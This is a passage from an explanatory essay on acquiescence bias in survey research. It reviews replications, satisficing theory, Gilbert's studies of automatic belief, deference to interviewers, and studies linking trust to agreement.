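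Removing them reversed the result. With each step up in education, the gap between versions shrank by 0.01 points in the original regression but grew by 2.4 points in the corrected one. Hill and Roberts published a correction in January 2025, saying that the tiny original coefficients should have alerted them. Their main findings did not change, but they asked readers to conclude that acquiescence rises with education and called for further study of this surprising result.

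Cruz and colleagues considered three explanations, the first of which was fraud. Few people have postgraduate degrees, so even a small number of false claims can distort the results for that group. Suppose 10 percent of a sample have such a degree and another 3 percent falsely claim one. Almost a quarter of the self-described postgraduates would then not have the degree, and if those people also ticked "true" without reading, postgraduates would seem unusually acquiescent. The original data fit this account, since self-described postgraduates were the most likely to endorse false rumors, whichever party the rumors suited.

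Educated people might instead half remember the events and defer to the researcher about the details. They might also dislike admitting ignorance. In the original survey, postgraduates answered "not sure" about 32 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for people with a high school education or less.

To test these ideas, Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 on two online panels. They used the original platform, Lucid, now part of Cint, and Bovitz–Forthright, which has a better record for response quality. Bovitz–Forthright also keeps profiles of its members, so the team could check each respondent's stated education. They registered their plans in advance, added eight questions about the 2024 election, and randomly decided whether each respondent would see a "not sure" option. The table shows their estimates, along with their reanalysis of the 2020 data.

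| Survey | Respondents | Gap (points) | Half the gap (points) | Change in gap per education category (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lucid, 2020 | 1,400 | 14.7 | 7.4 | +2.2 |
| Lucid/Cint, 2025 | 2,193 | 11.7 | 5.9 | +1.2 |
| Bovitz, 2025 | 3,036 | 4.9 | 2.5 | −0.3 |

The 2020 figures leave out people who support neither party, as Hill and Roberts did, but including them doesn't change the main results. On Lucid/Cint, the gap was again large and again grew with reported education. On Bovitz, it was less than half as large, and the small change with education was indistinguishable from zero. The two 2025 panels answered the same questions in the same month, so the difference between them must come from the respondents. Fraud may not explain all of it, because people were not randomly assigned to panels and may differ in other ways.

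The other explanations fit the data poorly. One new question concerned the false rumor that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. Some respondents read that the city manager had confirmed receiving credible reports of this, and others read that he had denied it. On Bovitz, the wording made no significant difference at any level of education. On Lucid/Cint, it made a difference of nearly 25 points among self-described postgraduates and none among anyone else. If real postgraduates were deferring to the researcher, they should have behaved similarly on both panels. Acquiescence was also unrelated to scores on a short test of political knowledge.

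The "not sure" option affected acquiescence but can't explain the education result, because acquiescence on Bovitz did not increase with education whether or not the option was available. The wording mattered most on Bovitz when respondents could answer "not sure", even though the option gives people without an opinion an alternative to "true". This may be because the option attracts people who would otherwise have said "false". Cruz and colleagues count "not sure" as half an endorsement, so a switch from "false" to "not sure" raises endorsement in the positive-keyed version and lowers it in the negative-keyed one, which widens the gap between them.

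Attention checks removed only part of the problem. Respondents read a short passage about a local policy and answered three questions on it. About 66 percent of Bovitz respondents got all three right, compared with 41 percent on Lucid/Cint. The gap grew by 3.6 points per education category among Lucid/Cint respondents who got none right and by 0.8 points among those who got all three right, although the evidence for the smaller slope is weak. Someone who lies about having a degree can still read a passage carefully when tested on it. Hill and Roberts had also screened their 2020 respondents for attention but still got the misleading result.

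The supposed tendency of educated people to acquiesce more was therefore most likely an artefact. The Bovitz panel doesn't support the traditional view that less educated people acquiesce more either, since it showed no relation between education and acquiescence. Less educated people may still agree more readily in other settings, such as the spoken interviews that Conrad and colleagues studied. The likely artefact also casts doubt on other group differences from commercial panels, including the larger gaps that Hill and Roberts found in China.

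### What is left among attentive respondents

The best estimate for attentive people comes from the 1,985 Bovitz respondents who passed every attention check. Their gap was about 5 points and hardly varied with education. Under the symmetric model, a single true/false question would overstate belief among them by 2 or 3 points. This is much less than the 8-point average across Hill and Roberts's six surveys, but it is not due to chance, since the estimated gap for the whole Bovitz panel is 4.9 points with a standard error of half a point.

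Online fraud can't explain the acquiescence found in older studies, however. Krosnick's review appeared in 1999, before survey researchers came to depend on online panels, and the gaps it reports averaged 10 to 12 points. Those studies used different questions, and many used live interviewers, so they don't show that the Bovitz estimate is too low.

Large gaps can also appear in carefully recruited panels. According to *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025), panels recruited by random sampling provide markedly better data than volunteer panels, partly because they keep out bots and fake respondents. NORC's panel is recruited this way, and it produced the 46-point gap on the proposed cut to food stamps. When Hill and Roberts asked Lucid respondents the same question three years later, the gap was 32 points. If poor-quality respondents were the main cause,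 the gap should have been larger among the Lucid respondents.

A more likely explanation is that hardly anyone knew whether the cut was more or less than $60 billion over five years, and paying attention doesn't help people recall a figure they never learned. The Springfield rumor, by contrast, was famous, and its wording made no significant difference in the Bovitz sample. An average gap of 5 points is therefore a reasonable estimate of default agreement when attentive people judge claims about election campaigns, but it could badly understate default agreement on questions they can't answer.

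## Do people agree because they stop thinking too early?

Attentive people still show some default agreement, so bad data and loose wording don't fully explain it. Krosnick explains it as satisficing, a term borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. A respondent who starts out meaning to answer carefully may feel they have done enough after a few questions, with dozens still to go. Others never meant to try hard, perhaps because they only took part to meet a course requirement.

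Ticking "disagree" takes no more work than ticking "agree", so wanting to save effort doesn't explain why people agree. Krosnick offers two reasons why less thinking would lead to agreement, one for weak satisficing, where people cut recall and judgment short, and one for strong satisficing, where they skip both.

### Looking for reasons to agree

Suppose a survey asks people whether they agree that "my neighborhood is a good place to raise children". People testing an idea usually begin by looking for evidence in its favor, a habit psychologists call confirmatory bias, so a respondent might first remember the park and the friendly school. A careful respondent would go on to consider the traffic and last year's burglary, but one who tires before getting to them agrees. If the survey had called the neighborhood a bad place to raise children, the traffic and the burglary would have come to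 mind first, and the same person might have agreed with that too.

This is weak satisficing. The respondent has understood the question, remembered real things and reported their conclusion accurately, but they reached it after considering only reasons to agree.

Weak satisficing doesn't have to be common to produce the gaps that researchers observe. Let q be the share of respondents who stop early and agree with whichever version they see, and let t be the share of the rest who endorse the claim after a full search. Then:

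positive-keyed endorsement = q + (1 − q)t

negative-keyed endorsement = (1 − q)t

gap between versions = q

If early stopping alone caused the 10- to 12-point gaps in Krosnick's older studies, about one respondent in nine would have to stop early on any given question. The 5-point gap among attentive respondents on the Bovitz panel would require only one in twenty.

In strong satisficing, respondents don't search their memory at all. They read the question superficially and use its wording to find an answer that will seem reasonable to the interviewer. A question that asks for agreement makes this easy because it already states a position, and agreeing is more polite than disagreeing. Respondents can therefore accept the statement without considering whether it is true.

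Krosnick notes of lists of answer options that even someone with a confirmatory bias may find no reason to choose a highly implausible one. Weak satisficing should therefore produce little agreement with absurd statements, while strong satisficing should produce as much as usual. Hill and Roberts's results with fabricated headlines fit weak satisficing better, because people gave a headline the benefit of the doubt mainly when it suited their politics.

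### When people save effort

Krosnick names three conditions that make satisficing more likely: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. A question can be difficult because its meaning is unclear, the answer is hard to remember, the interviewer talks fast or something distracts the respondent. Ability includes general skill at complex thinking, practice in thinking about the topic and having an opinion ready. Motivation depends on how much people enjoy thinking, whether they care about the topic, whether they expect the survey to do any good, how the interviewer behaves and how tired they are.

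Much of the evidence fits this explanation. According to Krosnick's review, acquiescence is more common among people with limited cognitive skills and people who dislike thinking. It is also more common when questions are difficult, when respondents are tired, and when researchers have encouraged them to guess. People who acquiesce are also more likely to give every item the same rating and to choose "no opinion" when a survey offers it. Agreeing and choosing "no opinion" both save work, so it makes sense that the same people would do both on different questions.

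Krosnick argues that deference and personality can't explain these findings, but this seems too strong for some of them. People with limited cognitive skills may also have lower social status than the interviewer, which would give them more reason to defer. Someone who finds a question difficult may treat the researcher's statement as a hint about the right answer. And when people guess because they don't know a fact, thinking for longer wouldn't have helped, so saying they stopped too early is misleading. The findings on fatigue are more persuasive, because people get tired during a questionnaire while their personality and social status stay the same.

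The three conditions might also reinforce one another. For example, a difficult question should cause more trouble for people with low ability than for everyone else. *Personality and Survey Satisficing* reports that only one in five studies looking for such combined effects found any. Each condition could still make satisficing more likely by itself, but if their effects simply add up, the theory is harder to distinguish from three unrelated causes of poor answers.

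### Does understanding a statement mean believing it?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that the lean toward agreement begins when a person understands a sentence, before any search for reasons. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) takes this idea from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who thought that people accept every idea as they understand it and that rejecting it is a second step. René Descartes, by contrast, thought that people can understand an idea without taking a position on it, and then accept or reject it.

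Gilbert and colleagues compare the mind to a library. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so an untagged book is one nobody has checked. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction. This saves a lot of work, but a new novel looks just like nonfiction until the librarian has read it.

Both accounts predict the same judgments if people have time to finish thinking, so Gilbert and colleagues tried to interrupt them. They told 35 students that they would be learning words from Hopi, a Native American language. A computer showed the students 28 statements, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", for eight seconds each. The words were actually nonsense, so the students couldn't rely on their own knowledge. After most statements, the computer displayed the word "true" or "false" for three seconds. On a few trials, a tone sounded three quarters of a second after the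 word appeared, and the students had to press a button as quickly as they could.

The students then took a test with questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" They could answer "true", "false", "no information" (if the computer had never told them) or "never seen".

| Statement's label | Correct, no tone | Correct, tone | Opposite answer, no tone | Opposite answer, tone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
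| True | 55% | 58% | 22% | 17% |
| False | 55% | 35% | 21% | 33% |

The tone made little difference to the students' answers about true statements, but it reduced correct answers about false ones by 20 percentage points. This is what should happen if the students had already accepted each statement and the tone kept them from rejecting it. A general habit of guessing "true" doesn't explain the result, because when the test included statements the students had never seen, they wrongly called 8 percent of them false and only 3 percent true.

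But the experiment is weaker evidence for automatic belief than the 20-point drop suggests. "True" answers rose by only 12 points, from 21 to 33 percent, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .067). The other 8 points of the drop went to the remaining answers or to no answer. Even after an interruption, students called false statements "false" slightly more often than "true". Each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so the percentages for interrupted statements are based on at most 70 answers.

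Later experiments found similar effects on decisions. In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) gave people information about a criminal defendant and asked them to recommend a sentence. Some statements were labeled as false, and these made the crime seem either worse or more excusable. According to the essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, undistracted readers recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 6.03 when they made it seem more excusable. Readers who also had to watch for the digit 5 in numbers moving across the screen recommended nearly twice as long a sentence when the false statements made the crime seem worse as when they made it seem more excusable. *Belief*, a philosophical defense of Spinoza's view, argues from such evidence that people draw conclusions from what they accept while distracted,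 and don't merely store it.

Critics have objected to the made-up facts in many of these experiments. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann, in *You don't have to believe*, point out that most of the evidence comes from facts such as the meaning of a nonsense word or the habits of an imaginary animal called a "glark". Readers know nothing that could make them doubt such facts. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, people mistook false ones for true more often than true ones for false, as Gilbert had found, but implausible statements produced the opposite pattern. Vorms, Harris and colleagues made the same challenge to Gilbert's theory in a later journal article, *Plausibility matters* (2022).

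If people accepted every statement in the course of understanding it, interrupting them should leave them believing the implausible ones too. The reversal suggests that people judge plausibility very early, or that they use it to guess when they can't remember what the computer told them. The result is easier to reconcile with Krosnick's weak satisficing, in which a person needs to find at least one reason to agree.

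Street and Kingstone (2016) propose that distracted people haven't decided what to believe and guess from the context if a researcher makes them choose. This could apply to the Hopi experiment even though it offered four answers. Gilbert and colleagues told students to press "no information" if the computer hadn't said whether a statement was true. A student who had seen the word "false" but was no longer sure of it had no button for being unsure.

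If Street and Kingstone are right, an "unsure" option should reduce the bias, because people would no longer have to guess. But when Cruz and colleagues tested a "not sure" option in surveys on the Bovitz panel, the gap between versions was larger with the option than without it, though this may be because of how they counted "not sure" answers.

### From belief to questionnaires

Eric Knowles and Christopher Condon applied Gilbert's idea to acquiescence by dividing answering into two phases, as Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021) explain in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*. Respondents automatically accept a statement while understanding it, and can then reconsider and decide whether to reject it. Reconsidering takes effort, so people who lack the ability or motivation may skip this step and agree. Unlike careless respondents, who overlook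 what the statement says, acquiescent respondents have read and understood it.

In a 1999 experiment, Knowles and Condon showed people 50 pairs of opposite personality traits, such as "extroverted" and "introverted", and asked whether each trait described them. Someone who answered consistently would accept 50 of the 100 traits. People accepted more traits under a heavier mental load, and they took longer to reject a trait than to accept one. Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different styles, different times*, cite this experiment as evidence that mental load increases acquiescence. Knowles and Condon's experiment is more relevant to surveys than the Hopi experiment because participants were describing themselves rather than trying to remember what a computer had told them.

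The slow rejections may have another cause. Nieto and colleagues describe a theory in which people compare each statement with what they already believe, and need more time when the two don't match. An introvert can quickly verify "I am introverted" but has more trouble with "I am extroverted". "I am not introverted" is harder still, and "I am not extroverted" is the hardest of the four. In experiments by Swain and colleagues, inconsistent answers became more common in that order.

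This theory can explain excess agreement even if nobody accepts statements automatically. People make more mistakes about false descriptions of themselves than about true ones, and a mistake about a false description means agreeing with it. An introvert will wrongly say yes to "I am extroverted" more often than they will wrongly say no to "I am introverted".

Responses to statements containing "not" could show which theory is right. An introvert who gets confused by "I am not extroverted" will wrongly disagree with it, so if people make this kind of mistake, they should disagree with such statements too often. If people accept whatever they understand, they should agree with these statements too often. Both patterns may exist, since Bentler, Jackson and Messick thought that only some acquiescent people also agree with statements containing "not".

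Survey researchers have also tried to use response times to identify answers that people gave without much thought. *Response Latency Measurement in Surveys* treats fast answers as spontaneous and slow ones as deliberate, and uses the difference to look for acquiescence, though it acknowledges that the measure is coarse. A fast "agree" might come from someone who didn't think much about the question, someone with a firm opinion, or someone who agrees out of habit. Henninger and Plieninger found that people choose faster when an answer fits their response style, so speed alone can't show whether someone is saving effort or agreeing out of habit.

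### Does rushing people make them agree?

If people agree until they have had time to reconsider, time pressure should increase agreement. Recent experiments on related biases give this idea little support. Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021), in *Judging fast and slow*, studied the tendency to think a statement is true because one has seen it before. They expected time pressure to strengthen this tendency by making people rely more on how familiar a statement felt, but in three experiments it didn't. This result doesn't rule out an increase in default agreement, since time pressure could make people say "true" more often to both new and repeated statements.

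Rushing people can also make them present themselves more favorably. *Under Time Pressure, People Tell Us What We Want to Hear*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment by Protzko, Zedelius and Schooler with ten yes/no questions. The researchers asked some people to answer each question in less than 11 seconds and others to take longer. The fast group gave more socially desirable answers than the slow group or people given no time instructions.

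One of the statements described the respondent as "always a good listener". Someone could agree with this to look good or out of acquiescence, so researchers who used only statements like it could mistake the wish to look good for acquiescence. To test Gilbert's account with time pressure, they would need statements that are neither flattering nor embarrassing.

### Telephone and face-to-face interviews

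Telephone interviews are a more realistic test of whether distraction and low motivation matter. Robling, Ingledew and colleagues (2010), in *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode to health services research*, give several reasons why people might satisfice more on the telephone. The interviewer can't see when a respondent looks bored and so can't try to regain their interest. Silence is uncomfortable, so the interviewer may speak faster and leave less time to think. The respondent may also be cooking or looking after children. Krosnick adds that people feel more accountable for their answers when the interviewer is in the room.

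Krosnick's review concluded that acquiescence is more common on the telephone than face to face, but the wider evidence is mixed. Robling and colleagues cite Jordan and colleagues, who found more acquiescence on the telephone, and Holbrook and colleagues, who found the same in two surveys. De Leeuw found no difference between mail, telephone and face-to-face surveys. Jäckle and colleagues varied whether the interviewer was present and whether respondents could see cards listing the answers. The differences they found came from social desirability, not satisficing.

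Where acquiescence does increase on the telephone, it isn't clear why. Telephone and face-to-face interviews differ in speed, distraction and personal contact, and Robling and colleagues note that researchers have not always tested speed separately from the other differences. Still, satisficing would explain an increase more easily than deference would, since people should feel more pressure to defer to someone sitting in front of them.

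### Evidence against the satisficing account

Some results contradict the theory more directly. If people agree to save effort, those who care little about a topic should agree more, because they have less reason to think hard. People with weak or uncertain opinions should also agree more, because they don't have an answer ready. But Krosnick cites two studies that found acquiescence was no more common among people who considered the topic unimportant, had weaker feelings about it or were less confident in their opinions.

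Krosnick calls this the only evidence inconsistent with satisficing, but it concerns one of the theory's most natural predictions. It also counts against the suggestion by Saris and colleagues that people acquiesce most when they have no opinion to report. A defender of satisficing could reply that motivation depends more on how people feel about the survey than on their interest in the topic. Someone who cares deeply about abortion may still want to finish the questionnaire quickly. This would explain the result, but it would also mean that researchers can't use interest in a topic to predict who will agree by default.

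Vésteinsdóttir, Asgeirsdottir and colleagues (2021), in *Item-pair measures of acquiescence*, tested two other predictions. They gave a 44-item personality questionnaire to 849 students in Iceland and looked at 16 pairs of items with opposite meanings. Depending on the pair, between 4 and 52 percent of students agreed with both items.

To find out whether difficulty explained this variation, they interviewed 12 other people about the wording. Fourteen of the 32 items turned out to be difficult. Some contained words that people didn't understand, some combined two traits, and two were hard to answer even when people understood them. Students agreed with 55 percent of the difficult items on average and with 54 percent of the others. Difficulty also made little difference to double agreement, which averaged 22 percent in the 12 pairs with at least one difficult item and 18 percent in the 4 pairs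 with none. In the two pairs where both items were difficult, it was 20 and 7 percent. Agreement also didn't increase toward the end of the questionnaire, as it should have if students were getting tired.

Double agreement depended much more on how desirable the items were. Two other groups of students rated the desirability of each trait, and the average rating for a pair correlated at .75 and .66 with the share of people who agreed with both items. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues conclude that socially desirable responding was largely responsible for what looked like acquiescence.

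Their results are a good reason to distrust that measure of acquiescence, but a weaker reason to reject satisficing. Twelve interviews are too few to rank the difficulty of 32 items precisely, and 44 short statements may not tire a university student. *Disentangling individual differences in cognitive response mechanisms for rating scale items* notes that unmotivated people may save effort from the first question, in which case agreement would be too high throughout and wouldn't rise toward the end.

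### Why reversing the options doesn't settle it

Sadurska's personality test for Clearer Thinking found no significant difference between listing "strongly agree" first and listing it last. This comparison only tests whether respondents favored an option for its place in the list, so they may also have taken other shortcuts. Krosnick explains favoring an option for its place as a form of satisficing too. A person reading a rating scale from the top may choose the first answer that is close enough to their opinion and ignore the rest.

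A respondent who looks only for reasons to agree takes a different shortcut, because their search begins with the statement and not with the list of answers. Suppose that T percent of people would agree after careful thought, that default agreement adds δ points, and that being listed first adds ω (omega) points while being listed last subtracts the same amount. Then:

agreement with "agree" listed first = T + δ + ω

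agreement with "agree" listed last = T + δ − ω

Subtracting the second from the first gives 2ω, and δ cancels out. If T is 50, δ is 5 and ω is zero, 55 percent of people will agree in both groups. The researcher will correctly conclude that order made no difference but will still overstate agreement by 5 points.

The lack of an order effect counts slightly against satisficing in general. Krosnick reports that when people choose from a list of categories, the order matters more if they have limited cognitive skills, are tired or face hard questions. Acquiescence is also more common under these conditions. If Sadurska's respondents were saving effort, we might expect some of them to have taken both shortcuts, agreeing by default and choosing the first acceptable answer. But a six-point scale takes only a moment to read, so they had little to gain by stopping early.

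The two shortcuts can push answers in opposite directions. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions* explains that people who hear two options tend to choose the second because it is fresh in their minds when they answer. Respondents who treat "Do you agree or disagree?" as this kind of choice would lean toward "disagree", while those who look only for reasons to accept the statement would say "agree".

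## Do people agree out of deference to the questioner?

Satisficing theory holds that respondents agree because they put little thought into answering. Sociologists have instead explained acquiescence as deference to the person asking.

Some of this deference may be courtesy. Krosnick describes respondents who see the interviewer or researcher as their social superior and agree with what that person seems to assert out of respect, though they may privately think it is wrong.

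People may also defer because they treat the statement as a clue to the right answer. Saris and colleagues explain that the agree/disagree format can unintentionally suggest that the researcher believes the statement. Respondents who feel they have lower status may then defer to the researcher's apparent expertise, without hiding an opinion of their own.

Respondents do look for clues of this kind. Krosnick describes experiments from 1990 on the order of information within a question. People assumed that researchers mention background first and the important points later, so they gave more weight to whatever came last, even though the researchers hadn't meant the order to communicate anything.

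### How courtesy and inference differ

Treating a statement as a clue can be reasonable. Suppose a respondent thinks that researchers are one and a half times as likely to write down a true statement as a false one. By Bayes' rule, the respondent should update like this:

odds that the statement is true, after reading it = odds before reading it × 1.5

Someone with no idea whether a statement is true starts at even odds and, after reading it, ends at 3 to 2, or 60 percent. They would also give the opposite statement 60 percent, which leaves 40 percent for the original, so the gap between the two versions is 20 points. Someone who gives a rumor a 5 percent chance of being true would raise that to about 7 percent after reading it. Reading a denial instead would raise their confidence in the denial from 95 to about 97 percent, which leaves about 3 percent for the rumor, so the gap is about 4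 points.

Inference should therefore produce large gaps on obscure questions and small ones where people already have a firm view. Courtesy should produce agreement even when people know the statement is wrong, if they would rather be polite than correct. The largest gap in Hill and Roberts's surveys came from a budget figure that hardly anyone could have known, which fits inference better than courtesy. But satisficing should also produce more agreement on difficult questions, so this pattern isn't evidence for deference in particular.

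Paying people for accuracy could help separate the two kinds of deference, because a bonus gives them a reason to stop being polite but not to ignore a useful clue. Hill and Roberts still found gaps when they paid for accuracy, which suggests that courtesy isn't the whole explanation, although the rewards may have been too small to overcome it. In the 2026 replication by Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, educated people on the better of two online panels showed no special tendency to defer to the researcher about events they might half remember.

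### Interviews across a status gap

In 1960 the sociologists Lenski and Leggett tested in Detroit whether people agree out of deference. They expected people of low status to feel obliged to agree with middle-class interviewers. The interviewers presented a cross-section of the city's residents with two contradictory statements, spaced far apart in the interview, and nearly 8 percent agreed with both.

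Lenski and Leggett saw this as the effect they had predicted. They argued that a research interview always creates a social relationship, which affects what the answers mean. They also thought the result cast doubt on the F scale and the A-scale, a measure of alienation from society.

The 8 percent figure is weak evidence for deference by itself. People can also agree with both statements because they are tired, careless or confused. The figure is also much lower than the 22 percent average in the seven studies Krosnick reviewed. If deference were the cause, the people who agreed twice should mostly have lower status than the interviewer. But that pattern could also arise because people with lower status usually have less schooling and may find the questions harder.

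Krosnick cites the Detroit study and a 1971 paper by Carr for the status explanation, as do Saris and colleagues. According to Krosnick's review, some later studies found more acquiescence among people of lower status, but just as many did not.

An even split among the studies probably means that status, or something that accompanies it such as education, matters in some surveys and not in others. If status had no effect, only about one study in forty should find a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction by chance. Half of them would be very unlikely to find one, unless journals had rejected or never received most of the studies that found nothing.

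Researchers could learn more by varying the interviewer's status while keeping the respondents comparable. Deferential respondents should agree more often with a professor than with a student interviewer, while tired respondents should agree equally often with both. Conrad and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Davis and others that found no evidence that interviewers' characteristics affected acquiescence among Latino respondents in the United States. This is weak evidence against the status explanation, because a survey's interviewers may not differ much in status.

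If people acquiesce out of deference, they should also defer in other situations. Krosnick reports that some studies found acquiescent people more likely to conform to others' views and comply with requests, but that a larger number found no such relationship.

Since the 1980s, many psychologists have believed that people with intellectual disabilities tend to say yes when in doubt. *Questioning the answer* describes how Mark Rapley and Charles Antaki examined recorded conversations in detail and criticized psychologists for attributing agreement to individuals when the circumstances had produced it. The way a tester asks a question may affect the result as much as the person answering does. If so, someone who seems acquiescent with one questioner may not be acquiescent with another.

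### Confirming thoughts that people never had

Deference to expertise makes most sense when the questioner could know more than the respondent. Conrad and colleagues asked respondents about what they had just been thinking, which a questioner could not know better than the respondents did.

The team ran an experiment as part of a test of a draft questionnaire about health, family and cultural values. An interviewer in such a test might ask, "Did you think the question was asking about your expenses for prescription medicine?" If people say yes when they didn't think that, the researchers may rewrite a question that was already clear.

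Conrad and colleagues randomly assigned people to leading or open follow-up questions and analyzed 67 of the interviews, 41 with leading questions and 26 with open ones. One draft item asked how much women should feel comfortable voicing their opinions to men. In the leading follow-up, interviewers asked whether respondents had thought only about opinions on things that affect the women's families. In the open follow-ups, interviewers asked respondents how they had understood the question and listed possible answers only if respondents got stuck. The table shows the average percentage of follow-up questions that people answered in each way.

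| Response | Leading questions | Open questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported only the unlikely interpretation | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| Reported it together with another interpretation | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Reported a different interpretation | 13.3% | 74.1% |
| Said no without giving an alternative | 41.6% | Not applicable |

People who heard leading questions reported only the unlikely interpretation four times as often as people who heard open questions. The paper's abstract gives this ratio as over five, but two ratios appear to have been swapped there. The larger ratio is for different interpretations, which people gave between five and six times as often when the questions were open.

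If we also count people who reported the unlikely interpretation together with another one, the percentages are 45.2 and 22.8, so the ratio falls to about two. This comparison probably makes the leading questions look better than they should, because many of them asked whether people had thought *only* of the unlikely interpretation, and anyone who had also thought of another should have said no.

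People without a bachelor's degree accounted for most of the difference. They affirmed the unlikely interpretation, alone or with another, in response to 21 percent of the open questions and 53 percent of the leading questions, an increase of about 32 points. Among graduates, the figure rose by only 5 points, from 26 to 31 percent.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the interviewers asked the follow-up questions almost immediately. Deference to expertise doesn't fit well either, because an interviewer might know more than the respondent about a budget cut, but not about whether the respondent had been picturing strangers. Respondents could still have taken the question as a hint about how a sensible person would read the item, and then assumed they had read it that way too.

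Courtesy and saving effort both remain plausible explanations, since saying yes is polite and also easier than describing what one was thinking. Conrad and colleagues favor effort, partly because Latino respondents, whom they had expected to be especially polite, did not affirm more often than others. However, they had only ten non-Latino respondents for comparison. They also didn't record who conducted each interview, so they couldn't test deference more directly by checking whether some interviewers elicited more agreement than others.

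### What remains on an anonymous form

An anonymous online form should remove much of the pressure to be courteous, because the respondent doesn't have to disappoint anyone face to face and nobody will know who disagreed. Conrad and colleagues say that researchers have found acquiescence mainly in surveys with interviewers, as we would expect if courtesy were important.

But removing the interviewer doesn't always reduce acquiescence. In De Leeuw's comparison, which Robling and colleagues cite, mail surveys showed as much acquiescence as interviews. The attentive online respondents in the 2026 replication had no interviewer either, yet a gap of about 5 points between versions remained. Courtesy toward a person who is present can't explain these results, although some people may be polite to a researcher they never meet.

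Respondents can draw inferences from a statement even without an interviewer, because they can still wonder why someone wrote it. A university logo on the form may make the writer seem more knowledgeable, so more people could agree with the same statement when the logo is there.

Prestige may also make people think harder. Krosnick cites a study in which people chose "no opinion" less often when the researchers described the survey's sponsor as prestigious. If people work harder for a prestigious questioner, they should satisfice less, which would reduce default agreement while deference increased it. The two effects could partly cancel out, which might be another reason studies of status have conflicting results.

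### Do trusting people agree more?

If people agree because they believe whoever wrote the statement, those who trust others readily should agree more often. Posten and Steinmetz (2022) tested this in six studies, reported in *Who's a yea-sayer?*. They expected trusting people to agree more partly because such people want to get along with others, and partly because they tend to think of information that fits what they have just heard. The second tendency is close to the one-sided search for reasons that Krosnick calls weak satisficing, so a link between trust and agreement could support either deference or satisficing as the explanation.

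Posten and Steinmetz's largest study used answers from 76,523 people in 51 countries to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and opinions. They calculated each person's trust from seven questions and their general agreement from 144 others on many topics. People who trusted more tended to agree more (a correlation of .25), and the link held after the researchers accounted for age, gender and differences between countries.

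This correlation may have little to do with acquiescence. The 144 questions asked about matters such as happiness and interest in politics, and trusting people may really be happier. Posten and Steinmetz acknowledge that the study can't rule this out. The order of the answers could also produce the correlation. "Trust completely" was the first option on most of the trust questions, and "very happy" and "strongly agree" came first on some of the others. A person who favored the first option would appear both trusting and inclined to agree.

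In a more controlled test, Posten and Steinmetz had 201 American online workers rate 24 statements about themselves. Half described independence, such as enjoying being different from others, and half described close ties, such as feeling responsible when a brother or sister fails. Scores on the two halves usually don't correlate, so the researchers treated total agreement as a measure of acquiescence. It correlated at .27 with trust, which they measured with a scale that included reversed items.

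But independence and close ties are both flattering, and people who want to look good may also describe themselves as trusting. Posten and Steinmetz therefore asked another 200 people to rate the same statements for the average American. The correlation with trust was .31, which makes it less likely that people were flattering themselves. However, trust is largely a good opinion of other people, so trusting respondents would naturally describe the average American favorably. Trust also correlated more strongly with the statements about close ties (.33) than with those about independence (.20), as we might expect if people were giving their real opinions.

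Study 3 tested whether the link would hold when answers affected someone else's pay. 200 people read ten film reviews and rated whether each writer deserved a $5 bonus, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 7 ("definitely yes"). More trusting people gave slightly higher ratings, but the correlation was only .13 and not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .073). Even a significant correlation would have been ambiguous, because trusting people may simply be more generous. The average rating was 3.72, just below the middle of the scale, so overall, people did not lean toward awarding the bonus.

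In Study 5, Posten and Steinmetz asked 242 people on a German university campus to agree or disagree with 20 factual claims, such as that Ayers Rock is longer than the Golden Gate Bridge. To vary who was making the claims, they told participants that a student had endorsed them all, and randomly gave this student a typically German or typically Arabic name. Afterwards, participants rated how trustworthy they found various names, including the student's.

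People who rated the student's name as more trustworthy agreed with more of the claims, with a correlation of .16. But they gave these ratings after judging the claims, so agreeing with the student may have made the name seem more trustworthy. All 20 claims were also true, so people who agreed with more of them gave more correct answers.

Whether the name was German or Arabic made no significant difference to agreement, even though participants rated the German names as more trustworthy on average (6.6 against 5.5 out of 10). However, the study was too small to show whether people defer more to a source they trust more. Given the correlation of .16, a difference of about one point in trustworthiness should change agreement by only about 0.07 standard deviations. With roughly 120 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of more than about a third of a standard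 deviation. The analysis also adjusted for each participant's trust in the name, which would hide an effect that worked through trust.

Study 4 is the most informative of the six because the participants had no statement to evaluate. Posten and Steinmetz told 218 online workers that they would be judging an advertisement. The default was advertisement 392, but they could switch to 576. For some participants, the numbers were reversed. Nobody saw either advertisement before choosing. Everyone had to select "stay" or "switch", so keeping the default took as many clicks as rejecting it.

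More trusting people were less likely to switch. Each additional point on a five-point trust scale multiplied the odds of switching by about 0.6 (p = .013). For example, if 30 percent of people with a trust score of 3 switched, we would expect about 20 percent of people with a score of 4 to switch. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 14 to 28 percent in this example.

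Saving clicks can't explain this result, and neither can a one-sided search for reasons, because there were no reasons to find in the numbers. Posten and Steinmetz think that trusting people treated the default as a recommendation from someone who had chosen it for them. But suspicious people may have switched because they thought the default was a trick, in which case the difference would come from their resistance as much as from other people's deference.

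In Study 4, agreeing with statements such as "Most people are trustworthy" raised the trust score, much as agreement raised scores on the F scale. The study may therefore have found, in part, that people who acquiesce in questionnaires also keep defaults. This would still be useful, because it would connect agreement with statements to a choice people actually made.

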